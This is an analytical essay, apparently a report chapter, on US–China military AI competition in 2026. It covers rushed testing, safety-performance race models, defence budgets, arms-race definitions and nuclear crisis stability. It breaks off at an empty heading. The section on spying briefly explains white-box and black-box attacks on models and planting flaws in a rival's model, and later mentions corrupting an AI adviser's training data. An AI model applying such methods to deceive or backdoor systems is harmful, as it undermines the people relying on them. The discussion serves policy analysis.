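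The most obvious change is earlier deployment. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. Seven flagship projects, ranging from AI agents for battle management to AI tools for office work, must give a first demonstration within six months, and their staff must report monthly on how fast they are deploying. The unclassified text calls for measures of speed, use, effect on missions and "model objectivity", but not of how often the systems fail. Because people tend to work hardest on what their superiors measure, staff may put less effort into preventing failures.

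Haste also affects which data a military uses to train its models. Offices in large bureaucracies guard their data, so Hegseth gave the armed services 30 days to hand over catalogues of what they hold, and gave anyone who refuses a request from the department's AI office seven days to justify the refusal. The US Air Force has built its data and AI strategies on the same "Speed Wins" priority, according to U.S. Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*. More data usually helps, but records collected for one purpose can cause errors in a model trained for another, and finding those errors takes time.

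Some Chinese researchers have reportedly used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to help train defence systems (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). This could ease the PLA's shortage of data, but a model trained on another model's answers may also learn the other model's mistakes.

Hegseth's memo leaves unclear whether he wants quicker tests or fewer of them. "Test and evaluation and certification" appears in a sentence about eliminating "blockers", next to contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. Nine months before the memo, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warned that American evaluation of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots)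 for national security was heading for a race to the bottom. It argued that these models should meet the same risk thresholds as any other safety-critical defence system, and that lower thresholds would damage American security.

Human review also takes time. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, quotes Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asking in 2016 how the United States would respond if competitors built weapons that could decide faster than people, even if they decided badly. A military can give up much of its human review without formally abolishing it. If software proposes 300 targets an hour and a reviewer needs two minutes for each, the work takes ten reviewers. A commander who has only two can keep up by allowing 24 seconds per target, so that people still approve every strike but check each one much less.

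Fear of a rival also makes a military more secretive about its tests. An enemy who learns how a targeting program fails can exploit the failure, so the military has good reason to keep the results secret. But secrecy also hides the failure from allies, outside experts and other parts of the same armed forces, who may then repeat it. It hides careful testing too, and a rival who sees no sign of it may decide that it can't spend time on it either. Scharre suggests that governments describe their test procedures openly while keeping the technical details secret.

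Older weapons programmes show that militaries sometimes cut tests short. Engineers on the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow condition but ran only 33, under what government investigators called "schedule pressures". In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case is evidence that haste can be dangerous, but not that foreign rivals cause it. Slow programmes can also rush. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from first idea to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon started producing it before its first test flight.

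### Why testing never ends

A military that wanted to finish testing its machine learning before deploying it would have trouble knowing when it had finished. Programmers can usually patch the flaws in ordinary software one at a time. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) explains that they cannot do this with machine learning because a trained model relies on assumptions about its data, and anyone who finds an input that violates those assumptions can fool it. In one example, researchers made barely visible changes to a picture of a turtle, and a model that had recognised the turtle perfectly classified it as a rifle.

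To fix such a flaw, developers retrain the model on examples of the trick, which can make the model more vulnerable to a different trick. Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, two specialists quoted by Hoffman, call this "playing a game of whack-a-mole". One research team tested 13 defences that had seemed to work against adaptive attackers and broke all of them. Systems that learn by playing against an opponent have a similar weakness, because they can become so specialised in beating their usual opponent that they are unprepared for a new one.

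Performance can also fall as conditions stop matching the training data, a problem engineers call concept drift. A program that learned to spot supply convoys last year will do worse once the enemy buys different lorries.

Even a very good system can fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Hoffman cites Sven Krasser of the security company CrowdStrike, who pointed out that if a detector catches 99 percent of attacks, an attacker who tries 500 times has a better than 99 percent chance of getting through at least once. If each try is independent, the chance is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3 percent. With five tries it is about 5 percent. Hoffman's argument is stronger for cyber defence than for most weapons, because hackers can often probe a network hundreds of times, while a missile crew may get only a few chances to fool an interceptor.

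Officials who want to field a system sooner can reasonably argue that another year of tests would not make it perfect. Testers can reply that some flaws are far worse than others, and that a year might be long enough to find the worst. Scharre reports that a 2019 independent assessment for Congress found the Pentagon's test processes "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Frequent updates make testing even harder. If a full set of tests takes 90 days and a new model must be in service within 30, troops will use it for at least 60 days before the tests are complete.

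### The safety-performance race model

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a study of international races for risky technologies, uses a two-player game to explain when a state will deploy a technology that it has not yet learned to use safely. In the game, the first player to deploy the technology successfully wins a lasting military or political advantage.

Each player has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both players can see. In every round, a player either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more powerful than its knowledge allows. At the end of the round, each player below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

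Players trade off safety against performance when they choose which version to deploy. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but a player that deploys the most powerful version it can build runs a risk δ₀ of causing a disaster, such as an accidental war or the theft of a dangerous cyberweapon. Deploying a version one level below that carries a smaller risk, δ₁. A player that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster.

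The winner gets a payoff of 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is between 0 and 1. Stafford and colleagues call e the enmity between the players. A disaster gives both players −1, so each would rather lose than cause a disaster. They still take risks because losing is also bad, and because the other player might win or cause a disaster while they wait.

In the main numerical case, one player starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. Each has a 25 percent chance of moving up per round, and the cautious option carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. A deployment fails harmlessly half the time if the version is at level 1 and 5 percent of the time if it is at level 2. With enmity at 0.3, the players' behaviour depends on δ₀:

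- Below about 17 percent, both players deploy their most powerful version immediately.
- Between about 17 and 20 percent, the player who is behind waits, because deploying has become too dangerous.
- Above about 20 percent, the leader waits too. If the other player catches up, both deploy only the cautious version.

Stafford and colleagues present their results as graphs. The figures below come from applying their rules and starting values to three combinations of enmity and risk.

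| Enmity | Risk of disaster each time a player deploys its most powerful version | What the players do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% | Both deploy it immediately | About 16% |
| 0.3 | 25% | Both wait, and deploy a cautious version if they draw level | About 4% |
| 0.6 | 25% | Both deploy it immediately | About 27% |

With low enmity, cutting the risk of each deployment from 25 to 15 percent makes the whole race about four times as dangerous, because the players respond by deploying more powerful versions. This is called risk compensation. But once the players are already deploying their most powerful versions, every further safety improvement lowers the overall risk. They reach that point sooner when enmity is high, so safety research is more likely to help between bitter rivals than between mild ones.

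Enmity matters even more in this model. Doubling it without changing the technology raises the chance of disaster from about 4 percent to about 27 percent, and higher enmity never makes the modeled race safer.

The effect of relative knowledge is less simple. A player who is far behind, with a system too weak to win, gives up. A player who is only somewhat behind will gamble on a system that might just work if it dreads losing. Catching up makes that player more careful, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. Stafford and colleagues multiply enmity by a measure of how well the weaker version performs. When this product is above a certain threshold, the race is more dangerous if one player is behind, and when it is below the threshold, the race is more dangerous if it is close. If the product is no more than twice δ₁, nobody deploys until someone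 has mastered the technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore gives no general support to the idea that close races are the riskiest.

In the model, only one player can be behind, and both players know which one. Chinese and American experts, by contrast, have each tended to think that the other country is ahead in military AI. If both governments believe they are slightly behind, both might gamble.

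Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a related model in which states may not know how capable their rivals are. They write that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into performance and too little into safety, though one that discovers it is far behind may drop out, which lowers the risk. They find that races are generally less dangerous when states can see each other's capabilities. The exception is a race in which even a small lead almost decides the winner, because states that learn they are nearly even then cut safety drastically. An official who believes that any lag in AI means defeat is treating it as that kind of race, so better intelligence might make the official more reckless.

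These models are theoretical, and their numbers do not measure any real rivalry. The game of Stafford and colleagues ends when somebody wins, but real competition in military AI has no such end point. The perfectly safe third level is also doubtful because machine learning is so hard to test fully, though Stafford and colleagues got largely similar results without it. The results also hold when an accident hurts only the state that caused it. Aviation accidents of this kind killed more than 15,000 people on American soil during the Second World War, as the US military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets.

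In terms of these models, Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment amounts to a bet that moving slowly would harm the United States more than the accidents that haste might cause. That could be true of software that drafts supply orders but not of software that picks targets, yet in the memo Hegseth applies the same judgment to the whole department.

### Why flawed software encourages spying

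Because machine learning has hidden flaws, a military can gain a lot by looking inside a rival's systems. Hoffman describes one reason for attackers to do so and another for defenders.

An attacker who knows a model's design, training data and training method can fairly easily work out how to deceive it. Specialists call this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little about the model and has to practise on a substitute, hoping that what fools it will also fool the real model. Repeatedly probing the real system might expose the attacker. It is often better to break into the training network well before any conflict and copy the model. The attacker could also plant a flaw in the model, which might spread to every later system built from it.

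The defender also has a reason to break into its rival's network. Nobody can harden a system against every possible deception, so the defender has to choose which ones to prepare for. The quickest way to choose is to look there for the ones the rival plans to use. A government with purely defensive aims could therefore hack its rival's most sensitive computers.

A rival that finds the intruder cannot easily tell whether it is preparing an attack, because the same copied files could help the intruder protect its own network or defeat the rival's defences. Since an attack would be so much worse, the rival may assume that one is being prepared, and it may send its own hackers into the intruder's networks in response. The rival is more likely to assume this if it overestimates how far the intruder's actions are aimed at it.

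Hoffman presents this as a possible worst case and calls the forecast speculative. It assumes that militaries will come to depend on machine learning for cyber defence and that the known weaknesses will last. Most hacking between states has so far been espionage or subversion that drew no forceful response.

The recent turn to commercial models may also weaken the incentive to break in, in some cases. An attacker can practise on a public model by buying access to it, or by downloading it if its developer gives it away. To fool a military version of that model, the attacker may need to steal only what the military added. The incentive is strongest for systems that a military trained on its own secret data and never let outsiders use.

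### American and Chinese plans and budgets in 2026

The most dramatic American budget request is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests and develops drones and the software that coordinates them. In April the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the group in fiscal year 2027, up from the $225.9 million it received in 2026. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports an increase of 24,070 percent.

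That percentage greatly exaggerates the change. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together all the department's unmanned programmes, including training and maintenance, so some of this money would previously have appeared under other headings. The whole request for drones and defences against them is a much fairer measure. According to ExecutiveGov, it was more than $74 billion, about three times the 2026 level, which is still very fast growth.

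The Pentagon was also unlikely to get the money. All but $1 billion of the group's funding depended on a planned $350 billion reconciliation bill, a budget bill that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. By June, Senate appropriators were doubtful about another such bill (Novelly, *‘A terrible risk’*, 2026). In November, House Armed Services Committee chairman Mike Rogers said a bill of that size was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). The bill that Senate appropriators proposed the same month includes an additional $3 billion for the group (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). This is a small fraction of the request, but about 13 times what the group received in 2026.

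None of these sums is a total for military AI. Drone budgets cover airframes, batteries and jammers as well as software, and the Pentagon's request put AI and data infrastructure in a separate category of presidential priorities, DefenseScoop (2026) reports.

China publishes no similar budget lines, so outsiders rely on procurement notices and speeches. CSET found 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and the PLA's requests to suppliers cover all domains of warfare. Most of the requests have fairly small budgets and deadlines of up to half a year, according to *Learning about China's Military AI Wish List*, a summary of CSET's work by the security company Rescana. If that is right, Chinese buyers may be in a hurry too, though the short deadlines could also mean that the projects are small experiments.

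More recent purchases involve commercial language models. A US House report from November 2026 cites procurement records in which the PLA sought servers that could run DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The records also mention "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on cyber ranges (practice networks for hackers), as well as less alarming work such as writing medical records. The Republican chairmen of the committees behind the report want wider limits on Chinese models in US federal work, so they had a reason to stress the alarming uses.

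In March China adopted a five-year plan for 2026–30 that continues the PLA's shift to what it calls "intelligentised" warfare (Nishanth P, *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*). In July Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system" and asked for rigorous, combat-oriented testing, according to Chinese state media (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). Xi's language is more patient than Hegseth's, but Xi was giving a speech, while Hegseth was issuing an order with 30-day deadlines. The PLA's internal orders may well be more urgent than Xi's speech.

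Few of these figures support a direct comparison between the two countries.

| Figures | How far they can be compared |
|---|---|
| US money for drones and counter-drone systems, 2026 and 2027 | Fairly well, if the 2027 figure is treated as a request |
| Money for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, 2026 and 2027 | Poorly, because the 2027 request gathers in other programmes |
| Growth rates of the US and Chinese defence budgets | Roughly, if each government counts the same things every year |
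| Sizes of the US and Chinese defence budgets | Poorly, because China leaves more out |
| American dollars and the number of PLA contracts | Not at all, because the number does not show what the contracts were worth |

### Is it an arms race?

Scharre argued in 2021 that competition in AI was not an arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and most private investment in it has nothing to do with weapons. He also applied a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. By that definition, two or more countries of roughly comparable strength are in an arms race when they raise military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of the rivalry between them and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, possibly reaching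 20 or 25.

The United States and China arguably met the other conditions, but not the one on spending. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget of more than $700 billion. That amount could double without much effect on the total budget.

The American budget has since grown much faster. The Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion for 2027, which Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) calculates is 42 percent above the 2026 budget. Without the reconciliation bill, the request is $1.15 trillion. DefenseScoop puts the proposed rise in general funding at 22.6 percent, still far above Wallace's threshold. But the 2026 budget also included one-off reconciliation money. Going by Bloomberg's percentage, the 2026 total was about $1.06 trillion, and $1.15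 trillion is only about 9 percent more than that, before inflation. The United States is either well over the threshold or just under it, depending on how one treats the one-off money.

Wallace was also concerned with government spending. The Pentagon spends one-off money slowly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* reports that almost a year after Congress passed the earlier reconciliation bill, the Pentagon had committed only half of the money. The committee calls its own proposal the largest annual defence sum of its kind in American history after inflation, but notes that it equals 3.22 percent of the economy, well below the Cold War average.

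China's official defense budget for 2026 is about 1.91 trillion yuan ($277 billion), up 7 percent, after rises of 7.2 percent in both 2024 and 2025. It is the eleventh year in a row of single-digit growth, according to China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026*. All three rates are above Wallace's normal range but below the threshold.

China's official figures leave out a lot, including defence research and development, where much of the AI spending would be. The Pentagon estimated that China's real military spending in 2024 was 32 to 63 percent above the declared figure, according to The Free Press Journal's *China Announces 7% Hike In Defence Budget Amidst World Chaos*. These omissions affect the size of the budget more than its growth rate. If undeclared spending is half as large as declared spending, and declared spending grows by 7 percent, undeclared spending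 would have to grow by 16 percent for the total to grow by 10 percent. Nobody outside China can rule that out, but the available figures do not show it.

The reasons for the American increase also fit Wallace's definition poorly. Senate appropriators name China first among four adversaries, but they put much of the money into missiles, ships and air defence after a year of military operations showed how thin American stocks were. Rogers spoke of a hole in the budget "that Venezuela and Iran have created". By the spending test, the United States and China are still not in an arms race. The American increase may be a one-year surge, and much of it has little to do with Chinese AI.

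Budgets are a poor guide to competition in software because an update can improve an army's forces at little visible cost. Richardson's equations, which track only spending, would not capture such improvements. Scharre accepts that rivals could fall into an "arms race in speed" in the biological sense, in which predators and prey evolve to outrun each other and neither gains. Each side would automate more to keep up, and both would end up with less control over their forces. Scharre also warns of a race to the bottom on safety.

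Recent American policy looks much more like a race of this kind. Hegseth uses the phrase "AI arms race" and wants the military to push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". CSET treats China's rapid prototyping as a reason for the United States to speed up its own purchasing, which is the kind of response that keeps a race going. Evidence that China is hurrying because of the United States is thinner for 2026 than for the years after AlphaGo. The Pentagon has put the phrase "AI arms race" into its official strategy, although Scharre had earlier advised governments to avoid such talk because it might encourage other countries to take shortcuts in testing.

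Militaries also have their own reasons to slow down. Horowitz points out that they want weapons that work and that they can control. The PLA's own newspaper has insisted for years that AI cannot replace commanders, though Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA can keep this promise. Xi has reason to demand rigorous testing, because he needs the PLA to be both effective and obedient. Even Hegseth's strategy calls for continuous trials in which operators give feedback within days, and some systems may improve faster that way than in a laboratory.

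These interests do not guarantee caution. Armed forces accept accidents that a civilian company would not. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the force. Scharre describes this as business as usual. Commanders used to such losses may also tolerate unreliable software, particularly if they believe a rival is about to overtake them. The Barrier Removal Board's waivers, and the tests each one cancels, would be better evidence of how far this has gone than any budget figure.

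## How perceived AI advantage makes crises more dangerous

A government that overestimates a rival's AI may have years to find the mistake in peacetime but only hours or minutes in a crisis, when the mistake can make attacking look safer than waiting. This argument is mostly theoretical. American strategists developed it for bombers and missiles in the late 1950s, and later writers have applied it to AI. Nobody has yet documented a crisis in which one nuclear power's beliefs about another's AI were decisive.

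### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Two countries may both prefer peace and still have reason to attack each other. If one suspects that the other might strike, it may strike first in self-defence. The other then has reason to fear that first strike, which makes it more likely to attack too. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether a small initial chance of attack could grow in this way between two rational sides.

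Daniel Ellsberg, then at RAND, worked out how much fear it takes to make striking first worthwhile. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, compared three outcomes for a government: no war, striking first and being struck first. The "critical risk" is the probability of an enemy attack at which the government would be indifferent between striking and waiting. In terms of costs, it is

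(cost of striking first − cost of peace) / (cost of being struck − cost of peace).

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a government loses nothing if peace holds, 60 if it strikes first and 100 if it is struck. If it thinks an attack has probability p, its expected loss from waiting is 100p, while its loss from striking is 60. Striking first is therefore the better choice only if the government thinks an attack is more than 60 percent likely. Beliefs about AI can change its estimate of the loss from striking first or from being struck.

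| What the government believes | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck | Striking pays if an attack is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes little difference | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Its own AI would help it destroy most of the rival's missiles | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| The rival's AI would help the rival destroy most of its missiles | 60 | 200 | 30% |
| Both | 30 | 200 | 15% |

A government that thinks it has a 40 percent chance of being attacked would wait in the first case and strike in the other three. This holds even if none of the AI works, because the government is acting on its own estimates of what it would lose.

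The example gives the government only two choices, although a real government could also move its missiles, call the rival or back down. It also assumes that striking first would be equally bad for the government whether or not the rival was about to attack. Ellsberg said of the framework that "at most, it is a machine for asking useful questions".

Ellsberg analyzed an American proposal from around 1960 to put unprotected, slow-reacting medium-range missiles in Europe to strengthen deterrence. Soviet missiles and bombers could easily have destroyed them in a surprise attack, so they would have added little to American retaliation. They would have been much more useful in an American first strike, and Ellsberg concluded that both countries' thresholds for striking first would fall. An AI system for tracking mobile launchers could have a similar effect, since it is most valuable before the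 launchers have fired. Missiles on submarines or in hardened silos have the opposite effect, because they survive an attack without adding much to the ability to launch one.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) found that mutual fear does not always escalate. He imagines an armed householder who meets an armed burglar. If both calculate coolly and know how likely the other is to shoot by choice, worrying about each other's worries does not affect whether either shoots. Unless that likelihood is already high enough to make one of them shoot, neither has a reason to.

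The result changes if fear makes people more likely to shoot by mistake. In a military crisis, such mistakes can come from imperfect warning systems, whose operators have to decide how much evidence counts as an attack. If they require too little, they may mistake a seagull for a bomber, but if they require too much, they may miss a real attack. A country that thinks an attack has become more likely will usually accept weaker evidence. This raises the chance that it will retaliate against an attack that never happened, which gives its rival reason to accept weaker evidence too.

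A simple example shows how much mutual fear can raise the risk of attack. Suppose each side has a 10 percent chance of attacking even if it did not fear the other, and fear adds half of the other side's chance of attacking. Both chances settle at 20 percent. If fear adds four-fifths of the other side's chance instead, both settle at 50 percent. If it adds all of it, both chances keep rising until one side attacks. Exaggerated beliefs about a rival's AI could therefore make a crisis more dangerous both by lowering the threshold for striking and by making each side quicker to believe that an attack has begun.

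### Fear that AI can find missiles and submarines

Accurate weapons made fixed missile silos easier to destroy, so the United States, Russia and China put nuclear missiles on submarines and, in some cases, on trucks or other mobile launchers. AI might help an attacker find them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how drones could watch mobile launchers for long periods while software combined the drones' images with other intelligence almost in real time. Sensors in narrow seas, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines. Task Force Ocean, a project of the US Office of Naval Research, has worked on training software to track submarines better than people can.

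Attempts to use AI to target mobile missiles predate modern machine learning. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, an American project of the late 1980s. Its software was meant to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles, but the AI of the time was not good enough.

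Geist and Lohn argue that a system for tracking missiles "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". The threatened country cannot confirm that the system doesn't work or be sure that its owner would never use it, so it has to plan for a rival that can find its missiles. They cite missile defence as a precedent for technology that can set off an arms race even if it doesn't work. Their argument draws on three workshops, each with 15 to 19 people, that RAND held for AI researchers and nuclear specialists in May and June 2017.

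They also suggest that a system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that works. A country that had certainly lost its deterrent might see no point in fighting. But a country has a motive to fire its missiles early if it thinks some would survive today and fewer would next year, or after the first hour of a war. The system's owner, meanwhile, may be confident enough to take risks.

Russia's choice of missiles gives some support to the claim that fear alone can change a country's forces. Around 2000, Moscow planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones, but it later began developing the Sarmat, a heavy silo-based missile with several warheads. Geist and Lohn attribute the change to worries that the United States could threaten the mobile missiles. Because Russia could not count on a silo surviving an attack, it would have to launch during the attack rather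 than retaliate afterwards, which puts great pressure on its leaders to fire first in a crisis. However, this is Geist and Lohn's interpretation of Russian motives, and Moscow was worried about American missile defences and precise conventional weapons as well as about AI.

There are fairly strong technical reasons to doubt that an attack on all of a country's mobile launchers would succeed. Horowitz points out that the attacker has to keep track of every launcher at once, pass the positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they move. If a launcher truck drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the weapon takes half an hour to arrive, the truck could be anywhere in a circle of more than 1,200 square kilometres.

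An attacker who is very likely to destroy any one launcher is still unlikely to destroy them all. Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers. If the chances are independent, about five launchers would survive on average, and the attacker would have only a 0.6 percent chance of destroying every one. At 99 percent per launcher, the chance of destroying all 100 is still only about 37 percent. The errors are probably not independent when the same software finds every target, because a decoy that works once may work everywhere. This should make a cautious attacker even less confident.

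Submarines are harder to find because small underwater drones have little power and cannot easily send what they detect through seawater. Horowitz doubts that AI alone could solve these problems, since covering even the known choke points used by British and Chinese submarines would take very many sensors and much better batteries.

Participants in the RAND workshops disagreed about whether AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. One group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, thought it could. Another, which included a leading expert on AI systems that generate fake examples, thought that most learning systems are inherently vulnerable to deception and that countries would exploit this to hide their launchers. In the last workshop, participants suggested attacking the sensors and communications that feed the AI rather than the AI itself.

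AI has improved so much since then that doubts about what software can recognise are now much less convincing, but doubts about batteries, underwater communication and missile flight times remain more credible. Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if these other technologies also advanced faster than most experts expect.

These doubts make a disarming strike unlikely, but they calm a crisis only if the threatened government shares them. Even then, a planner in Beijing who knows that several Chinese missiles would probably survive an American strike may not trust Washington to have reached the same conclusion.

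### Less time to decide

Armed forces want AI partly because it lets them act at what Robert Work called "machine speed". Horowitz describes how this could affect decisions about nuclear weapons even if no AI is used in nuclear systems. Leaders may fear that they will lose a conventional war, or be killed in an attack, before they can make a considered decision about nuclear use. They might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. They might also give field commanders advance authority to fire, known as pre-delegation. Both policies save time by removing a chance to discover a mistake. Hurried people also rely more on intuition than on careful reasoning.

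In September 1983, six weeks before the Able Archer exercise, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Oko used no machine learning, but the case shows how much can depend on one person's willingness to doubt a machine and on how plausible an attack seems when the alarm sounds.

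Suppose a warning system detects 90 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time when there is no attack. If leaders thought the chance of an attack that day was 1 in 10,000, an alarm raises it to only about 0.9 percent. In a crisis, they might already think the chance is 1 in 100, and the same alarm would raise it to about 48 percent. A government that thinks AI makes little difference would still wait, because its threshold for striking in the earlier example is 60 percent, but a government whose beliefs about AI had cut its threshold to 30 percent would strike.

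Now suppose the government has time to check a second, independent sensor of the same quality, which detects nothing. The chance of an attack falls back to about 8 percent, so even the most frightened government in the table, with a threshold of 15 percent, would wait. A few minutes of checking can matter more than any plausible change in the harms being weighed, and a government gives up those minutes if it believes a rival's AI leaves it no time.

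AI might also give leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes 12 minutes to arrive and analysts need six to confirm the launch, leaders have six left. Software that could confirm it in one minute would leave them 11. Horowitz thinks faster recognition could reduce the pressure to launch on a false warning, if the algorithm is effective and people trust it to the right degree.

A country can benefit from its rival's better warning. Schelling compares rivals to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it, because they can do business only if both feel safe. In Schelling's model, a side that fears an irrational attack may gain by improving the other's alarm system or by visibly weakening its own ability to achieve surprise. American officials should therefore not automatically treat better Chinese warning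 software as a loss, because it might help China recognise that no attack is under way.

Horowitz adds that nuclear powers already plan for fast conventional defeats, so greater speed may change less than it seems. This is less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces share satellites and communications. An attack meant only to slow an enemy's conventional operations could also damage its nuclear command, and the enemy would have to guess which effect the attacker intended.

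### Confidence in a quick victory

Leaders may also start a war because they expect their own AI to win it quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that because AI capabilities are hard to measure, two rivals may each conclude that they are stronger and go to war expecting to win.

A standard bargaining argument, associated with the political scientist James Fearon, explains why a settlement is harder to reach when both sides think they have the advantage. Suppose two countries dispute an island worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each of them 15. If both think they have a 50 percent chance of winning, each expects to gain 35 from fighting (50 minus 15). These gains add up to 70, less than the island's value, so there are many ways to divide it that both would prefer to war. If both think they have a 70 percent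 chance, each expects to gain 55 from fighting and won't settle for less. Together they would need at least 110, which is more than the island is worth.

Secrecy makes it hard to correct mistaken beliefs about military advantage. Rendall and colleagues note that one side may have secretly hacked the other's systems, leaving the victim far weaker than it thinks when it enters a confrontation. The hacker could reveal this to prove its strength, but the victim would then repair the damage, removing the advantage.

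A military might take more chances in a crisis because it believes that AI has given it a clear view of the enemy. In Horowitz's life cycle of military technology, this danger is greatest while expectations exceed performance. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who know only a little about AI tend to trust it too much. Ministers and generals who have had a few briefings may fit that description better than engineers or complete novices. Wargames and simulated nuclear crises have tested some of these tendencies, but real decisions about war are much harder to study.

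A government that overestimates its own AI may be too confident of victory, but one that overestimates its rival's AI should be less confident and may give way. Geist and Lohn write that a country might win a crisis without making an explicit threat if its rivals fear that it can find their missiles. This could prevent a war, but it could also tempt a government to exaggerate what its AI can do, and a nuclear-armed opponent might refuse to back down. Geist and Lohn describe three ways a threat to nuclear forces could then lead to nuclear war: the opponent uses its weapons before it loses them, retaliates after an attack that only partly succeeds, or launches by accident.

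Chinese and American experts who tend to think the other country is ahead in military AI seem more prone to fear than to overconfidence, but a successful war could change that. American commanders who used AI in the war with Iran have learned something about fighting Iran, but it would be a mistake to expect the same speed against China.

### Second-strike confidence and the case for caution

Horowitz ties a state's use of AI in its nuclear forces to its confidence that it could retaliate, so these dangers should vary by country. Leaders who trust their deterrent can wait for better evidence, keep people in charge and leave old systems unchanged, while those who doubt it may see an automated response as their only protection.

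The United States has been cautious about automating its nuclear forces, which fits part of this argument. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. In 2016, General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, wanted the B-21 bomber, then in development, to carry a crew, particularly on nuclear missions.

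Late in the Cold War, Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order a response. They reportedly considered a fully automatic system, nicknamed the Dead Hand, that would fire the surviving missiles if it lost contact with the leadership. By Geist and Lohn's account, they rejected it for Perimetr, which would pass launch authority to field commanders but always required a person to act. Historians disagree about how Perimetr worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. If the account is right, even a frightened government kept the launch decision in human hands, though it loosened its own control over that decision.

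Modern Russia is a harder case. It is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a very large nuclear warhead to an enemy coast, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, so an outsider counting warheads would expect it to be among the most confident states. Geist and Lohn trace Poseidon to Russian fears about American missile defences and targeting. Horowitz puts more weight on Russia's conventional weakness, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. On either view, outsiders cannot infer a state's confidence from the size of its arsenal, so Horowitz's argument is difficult to test.

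Horowitz expects North Korea, and possibly Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than the United States, but treats this as a question for future evidence. The argument suggests that an exaggerated view of a rival's AI could indirectly make a crisis worse. If American tracking software makes North Korea doubt that its missiles would survive, North Korea may automate more of its warning or launch procedures. The automated North Korean system would then endanger the United States even if the American software never worked.

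Uncrewed nuclear weapons might sometimes make a crisis less dangerous. A small nuclear power could keep a drone at sea for months when a crewed submarine would have to return to port, and so feel less need to fire early. But nobody on board could notice an error or question an order.

The wish to keep control of escalation should also slow leaders down. Horowitz suggests that slight distrust of a good warning algorithm could even be useful, because operators would be less likely to accept its alarms without checking. But if they distrusted it too much, they might ignore it when it had correctly identified a false alarm.

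Some participants in the RAND workshops hoped an AI adviser could reduce human error in a crisis, and thought it reasonable to expect one by 2040 to help with at least part of the decision. Many of the experts at the workshops worried that an enemy could hack such an adviser, corrupt its training data or feed it false inputs. The possibility of deception could calm a crisis if each side were sure it could fool the other's tracking software. It would make the crisis worse if the software's owner did not know the software could be fooled.

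### The Chinese ship in spring 2026

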